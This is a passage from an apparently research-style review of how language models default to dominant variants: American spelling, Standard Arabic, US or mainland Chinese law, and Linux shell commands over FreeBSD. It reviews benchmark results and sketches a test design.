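| Model | Search questions: English | Search questions: British English | Reddit questions: English | Reddit questions: British English |
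|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0% | 51.0% | 75.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Asking for British English lowered the American share by 24 to 42 percentage points in the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points in the three smallest. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025. In the Portuguese test, newer models followed requests much better than older ones, so current models would probably do better here too.

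### Does the default mirror the data or exaggerate it?

By DiAlign's measure, the pretraining corpora were 72–80% American and the models' default answers were 66–79% American, so the defaults roughly matched the data.

But the models used greedy decoding, so their answers should have been more one-sided than the data. Falcon3 7B, which was in both tests, gave the American spelling a higher probability in every pair, yet DiAlign labeled only 66–74% of its default answers American.

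The classifier may explain the low figure. DiAlign has no neutral category, and because its score is a ratio, even a text with almost no evidence gets a label. Many 50-word answers contain no word or phrase that clearly belongs to one variety. If half of a model's answers contain clear markers, all American, and DiAlign splits the other half evenly between the two labels, it will label 75% of the answers American even though the model never used a British form.

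Longer documents are more likely to contain real markers, and documents in C4, one of the web corpora, average more than 400 tokens. Random labels therefore probably affect the corpus figures less than the answers, and the default could considerably exaggerate the pattern in the data without this showing up in the comparison. A better check would be to count the listed spellings directly in answers that contain at least one.

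Random labels also make overrides look more common than they are. In the same example, a model that followed every request for British English would still appear to write American English 25% of the time. The drop in the American share after a request is therefore more informative than the share that remains.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's coverage of the United States and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It was 93% accurate, with the publisher taken as the correct label. American and English news differ in subject as well as language, which could make the passages easier to distinguish than two models' answers to the same question. The published precision and recall imply that DiAlign labeled about 10% of the BBC passages American and about 4% of the HuffPost passages British, so it leaned slightly towards American even on news.

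Longer answers to the British request were also more American. Their average American score rose from 47% for answers of up to 50 words to 61% for those of more than 150. StableLM 2 often exceeded the word limit and barely responded to the request for British English, so the longest answers may come mostly from models that wrote American English from the start rather than drifting into it.

### Standard Arabic and spoken dialects

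The dominant variant in Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic, the language of formal writing and education, while most everyday conversation is in regional dialects. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) attribute Arabic models' overuse of the standard to the scarcity of dialect text. They also note that models often blend several dialects.

Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, measured the overuse of standard Arabic across 13 countries. They asked models to translate dialogues from standard Arabic into the dialect of a named country, then scored how dialectal the results were, with 0 for pure standard Arabic. Human translations averaged 0.61. GPT-5 also scored 0.61 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67, but the smaller models Jais 7B (0.11), Qwen3 8B (0.10) and Hala 9B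 (0.06) wrote almost entirely in standard Arabic.

Translation in the opposite direction shows that these three low scores have different causes. For dialect into standard Arabic, human translations scored 0.03 and Jais scored 0.51. Jais seems to have left much of the text in the variety it received, so its low score on translation into dialect isn't good evidence of a pull towards the standard. Hala and Qwen3 scored 0.05 and 0.13, so they wrote mostly standard Arabic in both directions, as we would expect if there were such a pull.

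Hala clearly understood much of the dialect it failed to produce. In a separate test, it had to choose the culturally appropriate reply to a dialogue from three options, and it was right 73% of the time when the text was in dialect and 78% when it was in standard Arabic. Writing a dialect requires more knowledge than reading one, but Elozeiri and colleagues have more direct evidence of unused knowledge. They adjusted the internal states of two other Arabic models, without retraining them, and the models then wrote more dialect in response to standard Arabic prompts.

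A model can also avoid the standard variety but use the wrong dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues had models continue dialogues in a named country's dialect, then automatically identified the dialect of each reply. GPT-5's replies matched the intended dialect 99% of the time for Morocco and 91% for Egypt, but only 4.5% for Algeria. Yet 93% of its replies for North African countries were in some North African dialect, so most of the replies meant to be Algerian were probably classified as Moroccan or Tunisian.

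That could be a second pull, from a rare dialect towards a better-documented neighbor, or the software could be misidentifying the dialect. No reply for the United Arab Emirates was matched to the country, even when the Arabic was unmistakably from the Gulf, because the software often labeled it as Najdi, a Saudi dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues therefore advise reading the country scores together with the regional ones.

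### Rare varieties without a clear pull

Using a rare variety in the question does not necessarily make the answer less accurate. Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and the much less common Nynorsk. *norregel* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about figures in Norwegian law, with each question asked in both standards. The correct figure is the same in both, so these aren't diverging items, and the score doesn't depend on which standard the model writes in. Of 7,040 pairs of answers, 173 were correct only in Bokmål and 146 only in Nynorsk, a difference that could be due to chance. But two models did reliably worse in Nynorsk. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 11 answers were correct only in Bokmål and none only in Nynorsk, and for NB-Llama 8B the counts were 59 and 18.

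At the other extreme, a model may have learned so little of a dialect that it has almost nothing to suppress. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (Bui, Mager and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, in Germany, such as *Schimmes* ("hunger"). Given a definition and asked for the dialect word, the best model was right 1.51% of the time. If such a model answered in standard German, it would more likely be because it hadn't learned the dialect word than because it had suppressed it.

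The reverse task, defining dialect words, supports this reading. A model that recognizes a word but can't produce it should still be able to define it, but the best model defined only 6.27% of the dialect words correctly, compared with about 92% of the words in a similar English test. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the best score to 9.24%.

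## How strong is it between legal systems?

In law, researchers have measured defaults well but have hardly measured overrides. When a question in English names no country and the model has to give one answer, it usually applies American law. When the question names a place, models make more mistakes about some places than others, but few studies have checked whether those mistakes come from another place's law.

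### Questions that name no country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", without naming a country. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and in Chinese, with no system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's text), with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best response. An annotator who couldn't see which model wrote each answer then labeled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose law it relied on.

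Without a system prompt, an average of about 24% of the seven models' answers to English prompts assumed American law, and about 51% of their answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. When the models had to give a single response, these shares rose to 74.5% and 53.3%. Without that requirement, the models tended to answer English prompts by comparing several countries or describing general principles, which hides their default.

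This caution in English makes sense. Most people who write in Chinese live in mainland China, while English is an official language in dozens of countries, so English is much weaker evidence of where a user lives. But guessing the country from the language can fail in Chinese too, for example when an immigrant in Germany asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance.

The table shows how often each model assumed the law of its developer's own country, averaged over the three conditions.

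| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 49.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | China | 3.3% | 68.3% |

No model consistently favored its developer's country. When the Chinese-developed models had to give one response in English, they assumed American law more often than the American models did (81.1% compared with 69.6%). In all seven models and all three conditions, English prompts made American law more likely and Chinese prompts made Chinese law more likely.

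Wang and Suresh warn that their prompts are bare noun phrases and don't represent real questions, which often contain more context. The Chinese and English wording may differ in ways other than language, and companies may add hidden instructions to the models they offer online. The study covers only two languages and can't identify what causes the defaults. A second annotator labeled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

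The prompts also contain a few weak cues about which legal system is meant. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and two of the English prompts use the American spelling *labor*. Some of the measured default may therefore be a reasonable response to these cues.

Earlier chatbots had a similar default. In 2023, Ryan and Hardie put six everyday problems from a British law clinic to four chatbots for *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*. GPT-4 based its first answers about divorce, dismissal during pregnancy and a faulty washing machine on American law. The Open University's summary of the results noted that the chatbots often didn't make clear which country's law they were using, so users without legal training would probably assume that the answer applied in their own country.

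Ryan and Hardie then asked, "Is there any English law which covers this problem?" GPT-4 correctly described England's no-fault divorce and the steps for challenging an unfair dismissal. Since it could give the English rules when asked, its first answers reflected a default rather than missing information.

After the follow-up question, Google's Bard cited the right British consumer statute but still told the user to complain to the "Consumer Protection Agency", which doesn't exist in Britain. No American federal agency has that name either, so Bard may have invented it rather than taken it from American law. When asked about English divorce, Bard and Bing also described the law that applied before a reform took effect in April 2022. An old rule can also be a dominant variant, because people have had decades to write about it.

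### Questions that name the place

More recent models do very well on some questions that name the place. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts that could arise in China, California or Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

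When a multiple-choice question named one of the three places, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max chose the correct answer 98–100% of the time. The wrong options included rules from the other places, which these models rarely chose. But Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other leading models agreed, which removed many of the harder ones. Choosing from a list is also easier than answering from memory.

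Small models did much worse on German law. Qwen3 8B correctly answered 94.8% of questions about Chinese law, 89.6% about Californian law and 57.1% about German law. Either sparse knowledge or interference could explain the gap. Counting how often the model chose the Chinese or Californian rule when asked about German law would help distinguish between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only its accuracy.

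Open-ended questions produced far more errors in an older study. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 posts from Reddit's legal advice forum into short scenarios with no sign of location. The scenarios covered housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models from late 2024 for an answer, the exact section of the law that supported it and a summary of that section. Two lawyers divided the summaries between them and compared them with the published law.

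The table gives the share of responses with any hallucination, followed in brackets by the share with a major one.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.36) | 0.65 (0.46) |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 (0.13) | 0.58 (0.40) | 0.55 (0.38) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 (0.34) | 0.49 (0.36) | 0.63 (0.54) |
| All three | 0.45 (0.24) | 0.55 (0.37) | 0.61 (0.46) |

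The totals include minor hallucinations. In one response, a model correctly gave California's 21-day deadline for returning a tenant's deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Major hallucinations are more informative, and they were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

Gemini's hallucination rates are misleadingly low because about a quarter of its replies were that no written law applied, and the lawyers didn't count these as hallucinations. Excluding such replies raises the overall hallucination rates for the three models to 0.50 for Los Angeles, 0.61 for London and 0.68 for Sydney.

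Within Australia, the models did better on national law than on state law. Of the 33 responses that cited the national Fair Work Act, 39% contained a hallucination. All 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained at least a minor one. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data may include less text about smaller jurisdictions, noting that California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. Population can't fully explain the difference, because England has more people than California and the models still made more mistakes about London.

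How each place organizes its law may also matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, mostly California's large codes, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney, and the right law is easier to find among fewer candidates. The original Reddit posts were also probably mostly American, so the problems may fit American law better even without place names.

Models have also answered questions about some American courts more accurately than others. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on recent and well-known cases and on those from prominent jurisdictions. Among the regional appeals courts, they did worst on those in the center of the country.

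Those rates are from old models that have long since been replaced. Dahl and colleagues also worried that a model that knows Californian law better than Wyoming's could give users a "falsely homogeneous" picture of the law. That would be an example of the pull toward common variants, but their questions couldn't detect it, because getting a judge's name wrong doesn't necessarily mean applying another court's rule.

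### Whose law is in the wrong answers?

The city comparison has the same limitation. If a model gave a Sydney tenant California's 21-day deadline or an invented 17-day one, Curran and colleagues would count either answer as a hallucination, though only the California deadline would be a directed error. Their rates therefore show that the models were less reliable on Sydney's law, but not whether they replaced it with American or English law.

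The laws the models cited most for each city were at least local ones, and only 0.5% of responses cited a law that didn't exist. In one Sydney scenario, a defendant thinking of fleeing before the final court date wanted to know what would then happen to the case. The model described the court's power to issue an arrest warrant, but cited a section about prisoners whose parole has been revoked. Its summary used "bail acknowledgment", a term from New South Wales's own bail law. The model seems to have cited the wrong section for a local rule rather than applied a rule from abroad.

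*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026), a small study of data protection law, checked for foreign rules more directly. It asked three models which article covered a given subject in either the GDPR, the European Union's well-known data protection regulation, or Saudi Arabia's newer Personal Data Protection Law. The models named the right article for 94–100% of the GDPR questions but only 7–40% of the Saudi ones.

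In some questions, Alrajeh asked for a Saudi article on a right that only the GDPR contains, such as the right to move personal data to another company. The GDPR covers this right in Article 20, so a model that answered "Article 20" would probably be copying the European number. None of the 15 attempts produced such an answer. The models tended to name a Saudi article close to the correct one, or to reuse a few Saudi articles for many unrelated subjects. Sparse knowledge explains these mistakes better than interference from the GDPR.

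With only 15 attempts, though, a model that copied the European number 18% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never doing so. A model could also carry over more than the number. If it gives a Saudi article for a right that exists only in Europe, it may have transferred the right itself, or it may have accepted the question's premise that such an article exists. The prompt offered the correct answer, that there is no such article, as an option.

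In Alrajeh's study, models were unreliable about Saudi law in both English and Arabic, and neither language was consistently better. In Wang and Suresh's study, by contrast, the language of the question strongly influenced which country's law a model used. The results probably differ because Alrajeh's questions named the law, so the models didn't need to guess it from the language.

Confusion between legal systems might be easier to see when a model has to handle several at once. In another CrossLex task, models received the facts and a list of possible conclusions, and had to match each of the three places to its conclusion. Accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 43.7% for GPT-5.6 and from 100% to 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.7-Max fell less, to 71.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell least, from 98.3% to 86.9%.

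Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn the rules and still assign them to the wrong places. But the two lowest scores don't fit simple confusion. A model that mixed up two places would usually get the third right. When GPT-5.6 failed to match all three, it got about 2.8 of them wrong on average, assuming that the published scores for each place cover the same questions. Earlier versions of GPT and Gemini had also agreed on the answers to these questions when Yang and colleagues were selecting them. A problem with the answer format could produce scores this low, so the smaller drops for Claude and Qwen are probably a better guide to how often models confuse the three systems.

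Other researchers have only begun to treat the use of another place's law as a separate kind of error. *LEXam* (2025), which tests models on questions from law exams, lists common failures such as flawed reasoning and invented sources, but has no category for using foreign law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes "cross-jurisdiction transfer" among the problems to test for, but gives no rate for it.

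The effect would be most useful to measure in small legal systems with a large neighbor whose law is different. Louisiana and Quebec have civil codes, while the rest of their countries mostly follow common law, which gives judges' decisions more weight. Scotland, next to England, combines the two traditions. No published study seems to have counted how many of a model's errors about these places come from applying the neighbor's law. The Scottish Legal News opinion piece *Scottish law schools reject claims they are lagging behind on AI* says AI tools are often inaccurate on Scots law but gives no figures.

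Evidence about Canada is also anecdotal. Wang and Suresh cite a magazine report that accountants in the 2026 tax season had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. Without the original prompts, we can't tell whether the models ignored the word "Canada" or the prompts left it out. The strongest sign of interference in law is still Doyle and Tucker's finding that models did worse with real minority rules than with invented ones.

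### An inheritance in Taiwan and in mainland China

Taiwan also has a small legal system beside a large one, mainland China's, and the two share a written language apart from differences in characters and vocabulary. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese professional exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 81.0% correct.

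One question that every model got wrong concerns a widowed parent with two sons. The parent gives the first son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the second son 1.5 million to open a shop, then dies and leaves 3 million in cash. The models had to work out how much of the cash the first son inherits.

Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code treats gifts for marriage, for setting up a separate home or for business as advances on an inheritance, unless the giver said otherwise. The money for the shop therefore counts as an advance, but the money for study doesn't. The court adds the 1.5 million for the shop to the 3 million in cash and divides the 4.5 million equally, so each son's share is 2.25 million. The second son has already had 1.5 million, so he receives 0.75 million and the first son receives 2.25 million.

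In mainland China, Article 1130 of the Civil Code generally gives equal shares to heirs of the same rank, and the code has no comparable rule about earlier gifts. The sons would divide the cash, and the first son would receive 1.5 million. This assumes the deceased's parents are no longer alive, because mainland law ranks them equally with the children.

Eleven of the 13 models answered 1.5 million, which is wrong in Taiwan and right on the mainland. This looks like a directed error, but it could have other causes. A model that recalled no inheritance law might split the cash equally as the fair option. A model that recalled Taiwan's rule but applied it to both gifts would also answer 1.5 million. The other two models answered 0.75 million, the result of treating the money for study as the advance instead of the money for the shop.

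Using different amounts would distinguish between some of these explanations. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the parent gave 1 million for study and 2 million for the shop.

| Gifts treated as advances | First son's share, original gifts | First son's share, changed gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Shop only (Taiwan) | 2.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Neither (mainland China) | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
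| Both | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| Study only | 0.75 million | 1 million |

An answer of 1.5 million would now rule out the mistake of counting both gifts, but it still wouldn't show whether the model applied mainland law or a simple equal split.

Chen and colleagues didn't record which wrong answers matched mainland law, but their other results give little sign that the models were strongly drawn towards it. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong, and most of these concerned obscure rules, such as the law that organizes the National Palace Museum. Sparse knowledge explains those errors more naturally than confusion with mainland law. When the researchers translated the 2024 questions into simplified Chinese, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed about the same, although one might have expected the mainland's script to shift its answers towards mainland law.

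Qwen3 235B, from a mainland Chinese developer, earned the highest total score on the essay questions from Taiwan's bar exam when other models graded the answers. Mainland legal text may help a model with Taiwanese law wherever the two systems agree, which could hide errors elsewhere in the exam where the model replaces Taiwanese law with mainland law.

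## How strong is it between operating systems and programming tools?

FreeBSD users often complain that models answer for Linux, but we can't tell from complaints how often this happens. Two studies from 2026 ran model-written code on more than one operating system. Neither was designed to test whether models favor the more common system, but the results of one put an upper bound on how often leading models wrote Linux-only commands for simple tasks.

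### Why commands make good test questions

Unix-family operating systems share many command names. On Linux, FreeBSD and macOS, `date` prints the date and `stat` describes a file. But the options often differ, as they do for `sed -i`, and one wrong letter can make a command fail.

Researchers can also test a command by running it on FreeBSD and checking the result. The Portuguese results depended on a model's judgment of style, and the legal ones on lawyers' reading of statutes.

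Checking for an error message isn't enough, though. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on commands that handle awkward text, such as quotation marks inside a file name, and checked the files that each command left behind. Depending on the condition, 23 to 47% of the failed commands had reported success to the system.

### The same task on three systems

The table shows five tasks for which Linux and FreeBSD need different commands.

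| Task | GNU/Linux | FreeBSD | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the date two days ago | `date -d '2 days ago'` | `date -v-2d` | `date -v-2d` |
| Set the clock to 10:08 on 5 December 2026 | `date 1205100826` | `date 2612051008` | `date 1205100826` |
| Print a file's permissions as a number | `stat -c %a file` | `stat -f %Lp file` | `stat -f %Lp file` |
| Print when a file last changed, in seconds since 1970 | `stat -c %Y file` | `stat -f %m file` | `stat -f %m file` |
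| Give a network interface an address | `ip address add 192.0.2.1/24 dev eth0` | `ifconfig em0 inet 192.0.2.1/24` | `ifconfig en0 inet 192.0.2.1/24` |

According to GNU's *Options for date*, `-d` accepts a date in almost any common format, and manpagez's *Examples of 'date'* includes the phrase "2 days ago". The FreeBSD and macOS editions of *DATE(1)* instead describe `-v`, which moves the date by a number of days, months or other units. FreeBSD's `date` once had a `-d` option that controlled daylight saving time, but the developers have since removed it, so a Linux command that uses `-d` stops with an error on FreeBSD.

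The wrong command for setting the clock can do more damage. Linux and macOS take the month first and the year last, while FreeBSD takes the year first. If an administrator runs the Linux command from the table on FreeBSD, the digits still form a valid date, so the command sets the clock to 08:26 on 10 May 2012.

The two versions of `stat` use some of the same letters with different meanings. In GNU's *stat*, `-f` displays information about the file system that holds the file, `%a` means permissions and `%m` means the mount point. In FreeBSD's *STAT(1)* and the macOS edition of *STAT(1)*, `-f` introduces a format, `%a` means the last access time and `%m` means the last modification time. A command that mixes the two versions, such as `stat -f %a file`, runs on FreeBSD without an error but prints the last access time in seconds instead of the permissions the user wanted.

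Even the program for setting network addresses differs. Linux uses `ip address`, described in *ip-address(8)*, while macOS and FreeBSD use *ifconfig*. To keep an address after a restart, a FreeBSD user adds a line such as `ifconfig_em0="inet 192.0.2.1/24 up"` to a settings file. The system then passes the quoted part to `ifconfig`, according to FreeBSD's *rc.conf.5*. The names `eth0`, `em0` and `en0` are examples, since interface names also depend on the hardware.

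FreeBSD and macOS use the same commands in every row except the one for the clock, ignoring differences in the interface name. A model can therefore learn most of these FreeBSD commands from text about Macs, and the commands may be less rare in training data than the word "FreeBSD". If a model gives `date -v-2d` to Mac users but `date -d '2 days ago'` to FreeBSD users, it has learned the right command but doesn't connect it with FreeBSD.

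The right answer can also change with a new release. FreeBSD's `date` has supported `%N`, the GNU code for fractions of a second, only since FreeBSD 14.1. Before that, a Linux command containing `%N` was wrong for FreeBSD, and older advice to avoid it is now outdated. A diverging item must therefore specify both the system and its version.

### What FreeBSD users report

In *What to do, if chatgpt gives a wrong answer*, an October message to a FreeBSD mailing list, Franz (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "very often" answered his FreeBSD questions incorrectly and asked whether the project had a plan to improve the answers. The message includes ChatGPT's advice on reporting mistakes, which gives a hypothetical example of ChatGPT recommending an invalid option for `pkg`, FreeBSD's package manager. Even a real mistake of this kind would suggest that ChatGPT knew little about `pkg`, unless the option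 belonged to a Linux package manager, in which case ChatGPT could have replaced the rarer variant with a more common one.

Other complaints describe directed errors more clearly. In *FINAL*, a thread on the FreeBSD Forums, one user wrote that Claude "uses far too many linuxisms". He added a line to his profile saying that FreeBSD is not another Linux, and thought it helped. Another user said that models keep using Bash, the usual Linux shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and repeat the mistake after he corrects them.

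Programmers can reasonably assume that Bash is installed on Linux, but not on FreeBSD. According to FreeBSD's guide for Linux users, the standard installation doesn't include Bash, and the default shell is the simpler `sh`. A script that begins with `#!/bin/bash` won't start on a new FreeBSD installation, even if every command in it is correct.

These reports rarely include the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether they describe defaults, overrides or drift. In the FreeBSD Forums thread about improving ChatGPT queries, from about the end of 2024, a user had to keep reminding ChatGPT that he was using FreeBSD and `sh`, which is more likely to be drift.

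The user who started that thread recommended abandoning any conversation that goes wrong early, because the mistakes tend to continue. He had also seen some conversations reach a "sweet spot" in which the model understood the task. Both observations would make sense if a model's early commands influence its later ones.

These posts don't give an error rate. People are more likely to post about a bad answer than a good one, and few of the users said which model version they used.

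### Commands moved from BSD to Linux

QuoteBench has 56 tasks, including writing exact text to a file, renaming files with unusual names and replacing text with `sed`. For each task, a model writes one Bash command and can't see the result and try again.

In an early round of tests, Li and colleagues collected commands in BSD/macOS sessions and ran them there. They then ran the commands unchanged on GNU/Linux.

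| Model | Passed on BSD/macOS | Passed on GNU/Linux | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, without thinking | 78.6% | 87.5% | +5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with thinking | 73.2% | 82.1% | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 100.0% | +4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% | 96.4% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 87.5% | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.4% | 91.1% | −3 |

A model pulled towards Linux would sometimes write commands that fail on BSD and work on Linux, so its score should rise after the move from BSD to Linux. Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this pattern, and the other three models don't. The largest change was 8.9 percentage points, or five tasks. When Li and colleagues passed the commands through an extra layer of interpretation, which damages many of them, the changes were no larger and again differed in direction.

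The rises aren't good evidence of a pull, because a command can fail on BSD for other reasons. Li and colleagues also point out that the comparison doesn't show what the same models would have written if asked for a Linux command. The instructions they quote from their main experiments mention Bash but no operating system. If the early sessions used similar wording, the models had no cue about which operating system to write for, so the test could show only their default.

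The small changes also don't rule out a pull, because the tasks test quoting and many have a solution that works on both systems. If only 4 of the 56 tasks required different commands, a model that gave the Linux command for all four would gain just 7 points by moving to Linux, even though it had made a directed error every time it could. Every task also asks for a Bash command, so the tasks can't detect whether a model wrongly assumes that Bash is installed.

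The scores on BSD/macOS are more informative than the changes, because a command that works only on Linux must fail there. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed all 56 tasks on BSD/macOS, so it can't have written any Linux-only commands in that round.

A larger round of tests gives a similar limit for six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models wrote 8,736 commands, half as plain replies and half through a tool for running shell commands. Li and colleagues again ran each command on both systems.

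| How the model gave the command | Passed on BSD/macOS | Passed on GNU/Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Shell tool | 97.0% | 94.9% |

Only about 3% of the commands failed on BSD/macOS, so at most 3% were Linux-only. This is reassuring for everyday tasks of this kind, but less so for tasks where the two systems need different commands. If 4 of the 56 tasks were like that, 3% of all commands would be over 40% of the commands for those four.

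The commands from the shell tool did slightly worse on Linux, so the models weren't simply writing for Linux and failing everywhere else. They may have used options specific to BSD, or programs missing from the stripped-down Linux system that ran the commands.

### Python code for three systems

Python programs can depend on the operating system. For example, the function `os.uname()`, which identifies the system, doesn't exist on Windows, while `platform.uname()` works on Windows, Linux and macOS. A model trained mostly on Linux code might use `os.uname()` even for a Windows user.

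People make this mistake too. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (Silva, Farahat and d'Amorim, 2026) ran the tests of 500 open-source projects on Ubuntu Linux, macOS and Windows. In 56 of them, at least one test gave different results on different systems. The most common cause of such problems was file handling, including the direction of the slashes in file paths. The public code that models train on therefore includes many programs that work on only some systems, often without a comment noting the limitation.

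Silva and colleagues then gave three models 90 pieces of code, 30 of which would fail on at least one of the three systems. The models had to say whether each piece was portable, meaning it would work on all three. In a separate test, the models tried to repair the 30 faulty pieces. The general prompt gave little help, while the guided prompt listed possible fixes and described the symptom for 23 of the pieces.

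| Model | Faulty code missed (of 30) | Portable code wrongly flagged (of 60) | Overall accuracy | Repaired, general prompt | Repaired, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4 | 50 | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 39 | 56% | 33% | 70% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 12 | 7 | 79% | 43% | 77% |

A model that called all the code portable would have been right 67% of the time, more often than Llama or GPT-4o mini. But those two mostly erred by reporting problems that weren't there, whereas a model pulled toward Linux would assume every user had it and overlook code that fails on Windows. Grok 4 Fast overlooked more of the faulty code, which would fit such a pull, but it may just have been more reluctant to report problems. The question named Linux, Mac and Windows and asked about failures, which gave the models good reason to consider systems other than Linux.

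The repairs are closer to what a programmer would ask for. The guided prompt raised success by 23 to 37 percentage points, so the models could often write portable code when the prompt identified the problem. But the prompt also supplied information the models may have lacked, so we can't tell from the improvement whether interference or sparse knowledge caused the original failures.

Silva and colleagues counted a repair as correct only if it ran on all three systems and preserved what the program did. A repair that worked on Linux but failed on Windows would be a directed error if the user had Windows, but the published scores don't distinguish it from a repair that worked nowhere. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

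Neither study compares matched tasks across Linux, BSD and Windows. The Python tests left out BSD, and QuoteBench left out PowerShell and CMD, the two main Windows command languages.

The pull toward common variants could also affect the choice of programming language or library version. If a programmer asks for a rarer language and gets Python, the mistake is obvious. An outdated function call is harder to notice because the rest of the program can be correct. A function that a library has replaced can remain more common in training data than its replacement, because years of code that use it are still online. The cue to the right function is then a version number, which many people leave out of their questions.

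## How should a test for the pull be built and scored?

Few studies have set out to measure the pull, so much of the evidence for it is indirect. In a direct test, researchers ask a model the same questions about the rare and common variants and sort each answer by the variant it follows.

### Choosing the variants and counting them

The best pairs of variants, such as Linux and FreeBSD, differ on many items and have checkable answers. The researcher should specify the version of each system or the date of each law.

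The next step is to estimate how much more common the dominant variant is. Open text collections can stand in for unpublished training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a free search tool that counts exact strings in 45.6 terabytes of text, including two open pretraining collections and three snapshots of the web from early 2025. The tool searches raw text instead of tokens, so a researcher can count a string such as `sed -i ''` directly.

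That count alone would be misleading, because Mac users write the same command. It is better to count how often `sed -i` appears near "FreeBSD" and how often it appears near "Linux". The original infini-gram tool can do this, within limits that *Counting Clues* (2025) describes. The two phrases must occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, and a capital letter or leading space can change the result, so a careful count includes several spellings.

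Some words also have unrelated meanings. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because "post" there often meant an online post. Similarly, "BSD" is also the name of a common software license. Reading a sample of the matches will catch most of these cases.

Dividing the Linux count by the FreeBSD count gives the popularity ratio. This is only an estimate, so it helps to repeat the counts in several collections and report the range. With several pairs of variants, a researcher can also check whether the pull grows with the ratio.

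### Writing the items

Each diverging item needs one question and two different correct answers, one for each variant, both taken from official documentation. Each should also have a matching *shared item*, a question of similar length and difficulty with the same answer in both variants, such as how to edit a file and keep a `.bak` backup.

Shared items act as controls. If a model does equally well on them no matter which system the prompt names, a gap on the diverging items doesn't come from general trouble with FreeBSD questions. Shared items also reveal overcorrection, where a model changes a correct command only because the prompt mentions FreeBSD.

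The question itself must not hint at a variant. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies from their prompts, along with local terms for institutions. A researcher can also show the questions alone to people who know both variants and ask them to guess which one each question is about. If most of them choose the same variant for a question, the researcher should recheck its wording for hints, although these people may just be guessing the common variant.

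Finally, the questions should allow more than two answers, so that an error about the rare variant isn't automatically a directed one.

### Five prompts for each item

The researcher tests the model on each item in five separate conversations. The table shows the prompts for the `sed` question, with an invented operating system called Velnix.

| Condition | Words added to the question | Correct answer |
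|---|---|---|
| No cue | None | Either command |
| Dominant variant named | "on Ubuntu Linux" | `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` |
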